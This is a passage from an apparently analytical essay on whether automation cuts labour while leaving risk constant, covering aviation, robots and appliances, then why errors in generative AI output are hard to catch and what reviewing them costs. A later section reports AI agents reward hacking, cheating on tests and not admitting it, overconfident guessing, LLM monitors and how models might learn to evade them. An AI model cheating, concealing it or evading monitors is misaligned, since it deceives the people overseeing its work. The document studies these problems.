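The types of accident that became less common give better evidence that automation contributed. Terrain warnings and navigation displays arrived with third-generation aircraft, whose rate of crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower than the second generation's. Fourth-generation aircraft have electronic controls designed to prevent loss of control in flight, and their rate of such accidents was 91% lower than the third generation's.

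Total risk also fell, even though traffic grew. Jets made about 8.3 million flights in 1975 and 35.2 million in 2025, so the accident rate had to fall by about three-quarters to keep the number of accidents level. It fell by more than that, and Airbus reports fewer accidents in each decade than in the one before. Deaths in any one year are a poor guide to this trend. According to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), which covers a wider range of flights, accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, while deaths rose from 244 to 394, mainly because of two crashes.

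Responsibility per person also fell, unlike in the clerk example. Some first-generation jets flew with two people, but the Boeing 707 and the DC-8 needed three in the United States. That generation averaged 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights, or about 0.82 for each member of a three-person crew. The modern rate is 0.04, or 0.02 for each member of a two-person crew. If the average accident does the same harm, each pilot is now responsible for about a fortieth of the expected loss per flight that a crew member on those two jets was, because risk has fallen proportionally much more than crew size.

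### Rules that require equivalent safety

In 2017, Airbus and Dassault approached EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, about reducing the crew again. One proposal would leave a single pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. A later step would have one pilot fly the whole trip. EASA required either arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the first proposal in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They found that a second pilot does several things better than any available equipment. In an earlier simulation, a colleague noticed a pilot's incapacitation after 90 seconds on average, while sensors were less accurate, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired. Someone who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.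 A lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. In one experiment, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting colleague returned and they reviewed the decision together.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with a lone pilot is as safe as flying with two. They did not measure an increase in accidents, and manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot. EASA accepted the conclusion and will focus on testing advanced cockpit technology in flights with two pilots. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* puts a decision on reduced crews at the end of the decade.

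In September 2026 the FAA stopped letting one pilot alone fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two pilots (National Law Review, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, 2026). Over 18 years, these jets had about twice the single-pilot accident rate of the Citation models used for comparison. The FAA also found poor training and falsified records, so the aircraft's design may not explain the whole difference.

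Other industries have similar rules. French railways follow a principle known as *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices on the ground that they are as safe and effective as a device already on the market. In the notation used here, such a rule admits a new system only if

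p_new × L_new ≤ p_old × L_old

This rule is one reason automation might seem to leave risk constant. But it only sets an upper limit on risk per unit, so a system that halves the accident rate meets it, as does one that leaves the rate unchanged. If the regulator then compares the next system with the improved one, the limit falls. The rule also affects which systems appear in the historical record, since those that would have raised the risk may never enter service. It does not limit the amount of traffic, N, so total risk can still grow as traffic does.

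Proving equivalence becomes harder as an industry gets safer. If a new kind of operation completes n flights without a fatal accident, its true fatal accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show directly that the rate is no higher than 0.04 per million, an airline would need 75 million flights without a fatal accident, or about three and a half years of the world's fourth-generation traffic. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators, engineering analysis and judgement, and their decisions depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In 1981 the task force had years of flights with two-person crews, and it allowed a smaller crew because it could find no difference. EASA had no such record for the new proposal and withheld approval because nobody could show that it would be as safe.

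### Robots in factories and warehouses

Industrial robots reduce the labour needed for tasks such as welding and lifting, but their effect on total employment is less certain. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites studies that found worse job prospects for workers most exposed to robots and others that found gains in productivity and growth. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points.

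Workplaces became safer as robots spread. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared injury rates at American workplaces in areas with different exposure to robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between areas, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing. Gihleb and colleagues found no effect in industries that used few robots, as one would expect if robots were responsible. Research by Luo and others, described on the development economics website VoxDev, also links robots to safer workplaces in Chinese cities.

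These are rates per worker, so they understate the improvement per unit of output. If robots cut injuries per worker by 16% and the labour in each product by 20%, injuries per product fall by about 33%, because 0.84 × 0.80 is 0.67. Workplace injuries are also only part of the harm. American areas with more robots had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers and found that greater exposure to robots reduced disability by 5%, with no significant effect on mental health. The American increase may therefore have more to do with lost jobs and local conditions than with working beside a robot.

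Robots had a more mixed effect in warehouses. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) associates them with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon sites between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that kept someone off work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries included sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties.

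The two changes probably have a common cause. Robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, and the people who remained repeated fewer kinds of movement at a faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes posts by employees at robotic sites who called the work less exhausting but reported picking targets that were in some cases two to three times higher. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace.

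Whether total harm rose depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a non-severe one. If a site began with equal numbers of both, harm would fall as long as a severe injury did more than about twice the damage. The change in risk also depends on the unit of measurement. If the percentages are changes per worker, and each worker handles twice as many items as before, severe injuries per item fall by 70% and non-severe ones by about 11%. A company that measured risk per item would record an improvement in both, even though its workers suffered non-severe injuries more often. Robots likewise reduced the labour needed per item, but Amazon's total workforce grew from about 340,000 at the end of 2016 to 1.3 million at the end of 2020, partly through acquisitions.

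Other figures for the same company conflict on severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at other sites. The coalition counts injuries that lead to lighter duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues classify many of these as non-severe, so the results conflict less than they appear to. Amazon reports that its robotic sites had lower rates of recorded injuries and of injuries that led to time off work in 2022. Both the coalition's and Amazon's figures are raw comparisons, and robotic sites may differ from others in size, age and workload.

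### Household appliances

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan examined why labour-saving appliances had not given American housewives much more free time. According to the summary of the book in BBC Science Focus' *How AI is about to change your job*, dishwashers and vacuum cleaners raised productivity but also raised standards of cleanliness, so the work increased. Families with a washing machine washed their clothes more often. Many also stopped paying a laundress or sending the washing out, so the housewife took on that work. Some inventions mainly saved work for other members of the household. The iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so men and boys had less to chop, but cooks used it to prepare more elaborate meals.

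Surveys of how people spent their time support the main finding. The sociologist Joann Vanek estimated in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. A 2009 study by the economist Valerie Ramey found that weekly housework by women aged 18 to 64 fell by about six hours between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 from 1900 to 2005. Across the whole population, housework time per person increased slightly.

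If a machine cuts the time for a load of washing by two-thirds and the family washes three times as much, the weekly hours do not change. For the same amount of washing, the machine saves two-thirds of the labour, but the family uses the time saved to keep its clothes cleaner. Housework therefore contradicts the claim that automation reduces total labour, but not the claim that it reduces labour per unit of output. The surveys provide no evidence on risk because they did not record errors or harm.

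Automation sometimes only moves labour to someone else. BBC Science Focus describes a 2019 study of American grocery stores by Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Clare Elish. Self-service checkouts kept employees busy helping confused customers and fixing problems, while customers scanned the items without pay.

### Safety gains spent on speed

The warehouse targets and the extra washing fit a pattern that Woods called the law of stretched systems. *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002), by Woods and the physician Richard Cook, credits the idea to the organisational theorist Larry Hirschhorn. The law holds that people run every system close to its capacity, so they soon use any improvement to work faster or do more. If new equipment halves the chance of an uncaught error in each case and managers double the number of cases, R stays the same. If the extra speed also leads to more mistakes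 in each case, the gain per case disappears too.

Ships' radar is a standard example. It lets a crew detect other vessels in fog, which should prevent collisions, but captains who had it were willing to sail through fog faster. Airlines have used better instruments in a more controlled way. Between 1997 and 2005, regulators in most of the world cut the vertical distance between aircraft at cruising altitude from 2,000 feet to 1,000, because altimeters and autopilots had become more precise. This made room for more traffic, and the regulators required evidence that collision risk would stay below a set target.

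The law describes a tendency without specifying how much of an improvement people will use up. It is compatible with almost any result, since an organisation that became both faster and safer has also raised its tempo. Using it to explain constant risk requires evidence that the gain in speed cancelled the gain in safety. In aviation, volume increased greatly, but the number of accidents still fell.

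Risk compensation is the related idea that individuals take less care when they feel better protected. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded this way after the US government began requiring safety equipment, including seat belts, in cars in the 1960s. He found fewer deaths among car occupants than earlier trends implied, but more pedestrian deaths and more accidents that caused only injury or damage. He concluded that the rules had not reduced total road deaths.

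If safety equipment reduces the harm of a crash to people in the car by a share s, and less careful driving multiplies the number of crashes by k, the expected harm to people in the car is k × (1 − s) times what it was. Equipment that halves the harm (s = 0.5) leaves them no safer only if crashes at least double. If crashes rise by 20%, their expected harm still falls by 40%. The equipment doesn't protect pedestrians, so their risk rises by the full 20%. Partial compensation can therefore shift risk to other people even when total risk falls.

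The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), proposing that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Safer brakes or roads would then have no lasting effect on accidents per person; only a change in that target would. His best-known evidence came from a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked harder and took corners faster.

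Later evidence mostly contradicts the idea that people fully offset safety measures by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. Higher belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others more. A 2019 review of research on bicycle helmets found that 18 of 23 studies did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. American road deaths per person fell by more than half between the early 1970s and the early 2010s. Wilde's supporters can answer that the public came to want less risk over that period. But researchers cannot independently measure how much risk people want, so the same answer would explain any fall in deaths.

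Risk compensation seems most likely when people notice the protection and gain something by taking more risk, as when a taxi driver with better brakes saves time by driving faster. Many industrial safety devices do not meet these conditions. A terrain warning stays silent on nearly every flight, and it gives pilots no reason to fly closer to mountains.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason to doubt that technology makes dangerous work safer. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classifies systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone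 can stop it. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out problems.

Perrow argued that in such a plant, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident even if everyone does their job. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure produces them, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices helps only up to a point, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Managers also face conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses.

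Automation often increases both properties, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new control program repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The program responded as designed to a failure elsewhere, and the pilots had little time to work out what was happening.

Yet commercial aviation as a whole became much safer as its aircraft became more complex. Airbus counts the 737 MAX as a third-generation aircraft, so that generation's ten-year rate of 0.14 includes both MAX crashes. In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers studying air traffic control and aircraft carriers found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Perrow himself thought society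 should tolerate and improve aircraft, but recommended abandoning nuclear power.

The disagreement is hard to settle with accident counts because Perrow's argument is mainly about rare disasters. Suppose a plant used to have ten accidents a decade, each costing $1 million, and after automation has one a decade that costs $10 million. Accidents have fallen by 90%, but the expected loss has not changed. If the large accident came once every fifty years instead, the expected loss would be a fifth of what it was, but an observer with a twenty-year record could not reliably distinguish the two accident rates. Aviation avoids much of this difficulty because it has tens of millions of flights a year and the number of people a single crash can kill is limited. The difficulty is greater for nuclear power, which has far fewer plants and far larger possible losses.

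### How well the premise holds

| Case | Labour | Risk per unit | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Up to five in the cockpit, now two | Fell sharply | Fell, despite much more traffic |
| One pilot during cruise | Would fall | No proof that it would stay level | Not yet in service |
| Industrial robots | Fell per product; total disputed | Fewer injuries per worker; product faults not measured | Not measured |
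| Robotic warehouses | Fell per item; Amazon's total rose | Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones | Depends on volume and severity |
| Household appliances | Fell per task; weekly total changed little | Not measured | Not measured |

The premise that automation cut labour and left risk about the same fits none of these cases well. In aviation, which has the best measurements, labour and risk per flight both fell, and risk fell by far more. Factory robots also made work safer for each person. Constant risk is the minimum that aviation regulators demand before they allow a smaller crew. Mistaking that minimum for the result understates how successful past automation was.

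Past automation reduced the labour needed for each unit of output, but often did not reduce total labour, because output grew. Families washed more clothes, Amazon shipped more parcels and airlines flew more people. Airbus expects the industry to need 633,000 new pilots over the next twenty years, even with only two in each cockpit. It would therefore fit the earlier pattern if total work increased after generative AI arrives. It would be more unusual if generative AI did not reduce the labour needed for each unit of output.

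These cases do not represent all automation, because they come from industries where failures are physical, hard to overlook and recorded. Investigators have spent decades finding out why each air crash happened so that manufacturers could prevent the next one. Generative AI mostly does office work, but nobody kept comparable statistics on wrong ledger entries or misread cheques, so there is little evidence on whether risk rose, fell or stayed constant when offices automated.

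## Why errors in generated work are hard to find

Supervision by exception needs a way to separate exceptions from ordinary cases, as the software and rules did at Cabot Bank. Several writers doubt that generative AI provides one, for reasons that together support full review. A request usually has many acceptable answers, so nobody can test the output against a complete specification. Wrong output looks like right output, and nothing flags it. The errors are not concentrated in the cases that people expect to be difficult, so reviewers cannot read only those. Reviewers therefore have to read everything to find the exceptions, and firms lose the saving that came from leaving routine cases alone.

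### Requests with many acceptable answers

An auditor can check a payroll program by recomputing each employee's pay, because there is only one correct figure. A three-sentence summary of a news article could take thousands of acceptable forms, and nobody has a list of them. No written rule decides exactly which summaries are acceptable, so an automatic test has to check for properties that every good summary shares, such as the right length and no names that are missing from the article. Any summary that fails the test is wrong, but a summary can pass and still be wrong. The Norwegian summary with the false claim that Erling Haaland had been shot would probably have passed, since it was short, fluent and about the right footballer.

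*Ironies of Generative AI*, by Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, adds two complications. The same request can produce different outputs, so one good result does not guarantee that the next will be good. The systems also return something plausible even when a request is vague, so a user who leaves out an important detail still gets an answer, whereas an older program might have stopped with an error message.

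Some requests are less open than this. In *Ascertaining Learning*, the mathematician Osano (2026) distinguishes quick, limited checks from those that demand almost as much skill as doing the work. A student can check an integral by differentiating it, but judging whether an equation is a sensible model of an epidemic takes someone who could have built the model. The lack of a full specification matters less where a machine can do the checking, as with some computer code.

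Human work has the same problem, though. A law firm partner has no complete specification for a junior's memo, but still doesn't redo the research. The partner relies on the junior's track record, and on the junior to point out any paragraph that rests on weak authority. So an open-ended request doesn't by itself make full review necessary. The argument holds only if generative AI is also worse than a junior colleague at warning about possible errors.

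### Wrong answers that look right

A language model composes text piece by piece from patterns in its training data, using the same process whether the resulting statement is true or false. Its false statements are therefore as grammatical and well formatted as its true ones. Osano contrasts this with a calculator, which is reliable within its domain and gives no answer outside it, so its limits are obvious to the user.

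Asking a model how sure it is has not been a reliable way to find its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence, whether or not they were right. Human experts also misjudge their own accuracy, but they usually know where their competence ends.

Part of the cause lies in how developers train and test models. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, it pointed out that most tests reward correct answers and do not penalise wrong ones. If q is the chance that a guess is right, a guess then earns q points on average, and leaving the question blank earns nothing, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess earns

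q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive only when q is above 50%. AA-Omniscience uses the second kind of scoring.

Older machines did not reliably sound an alarm when they failed either, as the behavioural scientist Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* At the Texas City refinery in 2005, faulty level indicators misled operators while a tower overfilled. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed a valve as closed when it had stuck open. Systems also gave false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved a warning system that reported an American nuclear attack. Many automatic systems did not fail obviously, which is why Bainbridge had to demand that they should.

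Hallsworth suggests that generative AI differs from older automation because it appears to check its own work. Operators of older systems knew that instruments could mislead them, and good ones learned to notice readings that did not fit together. A language model produces explanations, caveats and apparent self-criticism, which invite the person to relax as if a second supervisor were watching the output. People who then discover that the self-criticism is unreliable have a harder job than before, because they no longer trust the output but still cannot see where the flaws are. Hallsworth offers this as a hypothesis about the psychology of supervision, without an experiment that isolates the effect. The hypothesis explains how a caveat can do harm. A warning that appears equally often on right and wrong answers does not help the reader tell them apart, but may still make the system seem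 careful.

### How often systems guess and cheat

Whether current systems give useful warnings can be measured. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share to which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

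In the earlier formula for uncaught errors, p = e × (1 − f × d), a refusal to answer counts as a flag, so f is roughly one minus this guessing rate. If a system would fail in 5% of cases and supervisors deal correctly with everything it flags, a guessing rate of 59% leads to uncaught errors in about 3% of all cases, compared with 0.2% at a guessing rate of 4%.

A model can know more than another and still guess more. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68 in every 100, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, so it also gave about 22 wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which together with its guessing rate implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Leaving partial answers aside, someone who checked every answer would find an error in about one in four from Claude and one in fourteen from Gemini.

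A more cautious model can leave more work for people. Gemini 4 Argon guessed even less than Carbon but had a lower net score, so it must have answered fewer than 56 questions in 100 correctly and left more than 40 unanswered or only partly answered. In an office, a person would have to handle each of those unfinished questions.

The rates have also changed quickly. In November 2025 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis found was 28%. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. The rate rose to 59% with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October. How often a model fails to admit that it does not know an answer therefore depends on the model, and developers can reduce it. However, the test covers only factual recall. A model that misreads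 a photograph or misunderstands a request has no gap in its knowledge to report, and may make the error without any sign of doubt.

Agents can also reward hack, which means exploiting a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. For example, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. This failure is hard to catch because the agent has fitted its output to the test that should expose it.

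The security company Gray Swan began publishing figures comparing how often AI models cheat in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Even the low rates matter for an agent that works all day. Gray Swan says in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". If an agent has 100 opportunities to cheat and an independent 0.8% chance of doing so each time, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

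GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least of the models on Gray Swan's tracker, but it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer. A buyer who looked at only one of these measures could badly misjudge how the model does on the other.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives it 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, where the next model had 39% and Grok had 78%. These tests tempt agents to cheat, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would fake ordinary office tasks. The Center's Mantas Mazeika says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating.

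AI agents that cheat rarely report it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 12.6% of its 475 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% of the same number. The models did not flag what they had done, and most did not admit it when asked.

Yet the institute (AISI) found these cases without having people read every run. It used another language model to examine the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, and compared that model's findings with cases that people had identified. A separate system can therefore flag an agent's failures. This monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Mazeika also warns that training can teach models to evade monitors, which would make the flags less reliable just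 as people came to depend on them.

### Judging work that someone else produced

Full review depends on the reader noticing what is wrong with an output. Psychologists have long known that people remember material better if they produced it themselves, which they call the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect*, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues (2007) combined 86 studies comparing people who had produced words or other items with people who had only read them, and found that producing the material improved memory by 0.40 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average producer remembers more than about two-thirds of the readers do.

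Those experiments tested memory rather than judgement, and most used simple materials, so applying their results to the review of a report or a program is an inference, though a reasonable one. The writer of a report has looked up the figures, dropped the ones that seemed doubtful and knows which sentence rests on a guess. A reviewer sees only the finished text and must reconstruct this knowledge or do without it, so the writer is better placed to notice a figure from the wrong year. But writers often overlook slips such as a misspelt name, because they see what they meant to write, so publishers employ proofreaders to read the text afresh.

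Simkute and colleagues describe this change in the user's role as a shift from production to evaluation. Programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, told researchers that they could not rely on their usual intuition about where a bug might be. Faced with many suggestions, some looked only for familiar keywords and structures, and others skimmed. The coding assistants also introduced subtle bugs that human programmers would not, so experience with colleagues' mistakes was an imperfect guide.

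*Ironies of Generative AI* identifies three further difficulties, and each takes attention away from checking:

- Generative AI rearranges the work. Users have to write requests and adapt the results, which are new tasks, and they lose information that the old way of working supplied. A programmer who searched an online forum saw competing answers and other people's objections to them. A code assistant offered a suggestion without the argument.
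- Suggestions interrupt. One experienced programmer knew what to write, but stopped to see whether Copilot had come up with something better. Even a suggestion that the user rejects has by then broken the train of thought.
- Easy tasks get easier and hard tasks harder. Autopilots relieved pilots on straight stretches but gave them extra programming to do during landing, when they were already busy. Code assistants likewise did best on short, repetitive pieces. Long suggestions, which might have helped most with a complex problem, were more likely to contain errors and took longer to understand.

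Most of this evidence comes from small studies of tools that are now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to how often current systems err. The findings about reviewers are probably going out of date more slowly, because obvious errors disappear first as models improve, and a person who rarely finds an error has less reason to read closely.

Hallsworth notes that a weaver who moved from the handloom to watching a power loom could still judge the cloth, and compositors who began using typesetting machines could still judge a page. The machines did the work, but people still judged its quality. By contrast, a radiologist who reviews an automatic reading of a scan is checking the judgement itself. Bainbridge made a similar argument about computers that outperform their supervisors, but Hallsworth extends the problem to work that consists almost entirely of judging.

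Reading every output gives people a chance to find each error, but they will still miss some.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Firms cannot rely on reviewing only the difficult cases, because AI models that can do hard tasks often fail at easier ones. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". Reviewing only the difficult cases works fairly well with human colleagues, since someone who can prove a theorem can normally count the cups on a table.

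*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests AI models with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test can measure whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again.

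The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several attempts, each of them got at least one right answer in every question family. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently reached 80 percentage points.

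Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a system that errs at random in 3% of its answers gets four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97^4). But the best models also failed at kinds of task that they could do at other times, so a supervisor who sees a system handle one case correctly cannot assume that the next, nearly identical case is safe to leave unchecked.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected exam questions that exposed surprising failures. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The results show that the best models make such errors, but the error rate on easy tasks in general could be much lower.

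The errors also clustered, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A firm that knew this could send every task that involves reading an image to a person, and check text less often. Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to where errors cluster, so someone has to find the weak spots by testing and repeat the tests when the model changes. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that models improved markedly on the exam within six months, so a list of weak spots soon goes out of date.

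The difficulty of a question is also some guide to where a model is unreliable. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in eight versions, with the options in different orders, and recorded how often they changed their choice. Every model changed its choice more often on hard questions than on easy ones. For a model called Jev, the rate rose from about 30% on easy questions to more than 60% on hard ones.

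This suggests asking the same question several times and flagging cases where the answers differ, a check that does not depend on the model's own statements. But this check would send many correct answers to a person for review. On easy questions with ten options, Jev failed to repeat between 16% and 20% of its initially correct answers in at least one other version. It would also miss any mistake the model makes every time, because the answers would agree.

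### Whether everything has to be read

The case for full review can now be put exactly. Keep f as the share of errors flagged, and let g be the share of correct outputs that a signal flags by mistake. People who read only the flagged outputs read a share

x = e × f + (1 − e) × g

of the total. If the signal is worthless, f equals g, and reading the flagged outputs is no better than reading a random selection. To catch 96% of the errors, people then have to read 96% of everything. In that situation the conclusion follows.

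The table shows how much less people have to read when the signal flags more of the errors, assuming that 5% of outputs are wrong, that the signal also flags 10% of the correct ones, and that people recognise every error they read. They read the flagged outputs first, then as many of the others as they need to. The signals that flag 41% and 96% of errors correspond to guessing rates of 59% and 4%, respectively.

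| Share of errors flagged | Reading needed to catch 80% of errors | Reading needed to catch 96% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 80% | 96% |
| 41% | 70% | 94% |
| 96% | 12% | 14% |

A very good warning signal removes most of the reading, but a mediocre one hardly helps when the standard is strict, because most of the errors that matter are still among the unflagged outputs. The conclusion therefore holds only for generative systems that give no reliable sign of their own uncertainty, and only where no other source of warning exists and the harm from an uncaught error justifies the reading. It does not apply to the best current models on factual questions. When a model misreads its material or fakes a result, its own signals are much weaker, so supervision by exception has to rely on an outside monitor or an independent record.

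A firm also has to find out which row of the table describes its system. The flags don't show this, so someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate among unflagged outputs is probably below 1%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to flights. Sampling takes far less time than full review, but it measures the uncaught errors without removing them, so it suits work where a few mistakes are tolerable.

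People affected by a mistake can also report it. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programs and graded them. The system recorded grades before staff had reviewed them, but any student could appeal to a teaching assistant, who read the transcript and the code. Students filed 23 appeals over 461 results. Thirteen of the appeals arose from a single recurring error, which staff then corrected for every affected student. Human examiners would have spent about 146 hours on the same exams, while running the system took a teaching assistant about 40 hours over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise to review the topics.

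The students could find the examiner's errors because they knew their own programs and cared about their marks. But students whose grades were too high had no reason to appeal, so the 23 appeals do not show the examiner's full error rate. People who read a false news summary are in a worse position because they cannot tell it is wrong unless they also read the article.

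## When checking costs more than it saves

Reviewing every output can still save labour if people check outputs much faster than they could have produced them. The saving also depends on how often the system errs and how long each repair takes. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* expresses this relationship in a formula for human time.

### The break-even point

As before, a task done by hand takes one unit of time, the AI does a share r of the tasks, and each of its outputs takes v units to check and, if wrong, w units to redo. With e as the share of outputs that are wrong, human time per task is

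(1 − r) + (v + e × w) × r

Before the firm used AI, human time per task was 1, so the saving is

r × (1 − v − e × w)

Labour is saved when v + e × w is below 1, so r affects only the size of the gain or loss.

If the AI does 60% of the tasks (r = 0.6), with v = 0.2, e = 0.1 and w = 1.5, each AI task takes 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.35 units of human time. The average over all tasks is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.61 units, so the firm cuts its labour by 39%.

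The condition for saving labour is equivalent to e < (1 − v)/w. That limit is 0.53 here, so even a tool that got half its tasks wrong would save time. Checking time matters more than the error rate because people spend it on every output, right or wrong. At the same 10% error rate, the firm would no longer save time if v rose to 0.85.

The paper itself assumes that redoing a task takes less time than doing it by hand, although checking and redoing together take longer. A w of 1.5 corresponds to a worse case, in which someone also has to undo the effects of the error.

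If the firm uses the tool to double its output, total human time rises by 22%. Output growth of 64% would use up the whole saving. Labour per task has still fallen, as it did with washing machines.

AI can save workers time without saving the firm money. In the model, workers can validate an answer only if they could have solved the problem themselves, so the firm has to hire people who can solve at least the problems the AI covers. When older machines took over a task, workers no longer had to do it, but here they still have to check the AI's answers, a burden the paper calls a "validation tax". The firm therefore employs fewer junior workers and expects more of them. If it had to pay them 64% more, the firm in the example would save nothing on wages.

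### When checkers miss errors

The paper assumes that people find every error. To relax this, let c again be the share of AI errors that checkers catch, and let q be the share of tasks done by hand that contain an uncaught error. People redo only the errors they catch, so human time per task becomes

(1 − r) + (v + e × c × w) × r

and the chance of an uncaught error is

p = (1 − r) × q + r × e × (1 − c)

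Suppose people err in 1% of their own tasks. If they catch 80% of the AI's errors, human time is 0.592 and uncaught errors rise from 1% to 1.6%. If they catch 90%, human time is 0.601 and uncaught errors stay at 1%. People who catch fewer errors appear more productive because they spend no time repairing the ones they miss.

The table applies the same tool, with the same 10% error rate, to a firm that starts with 100 tasks.

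| Arrangement | Human time | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks by hand | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100 tasks, quick checks (v = 0.2) that catch 80% | 59.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 tasks, quick checks that catch 90% | 60.1 | 1.0 |
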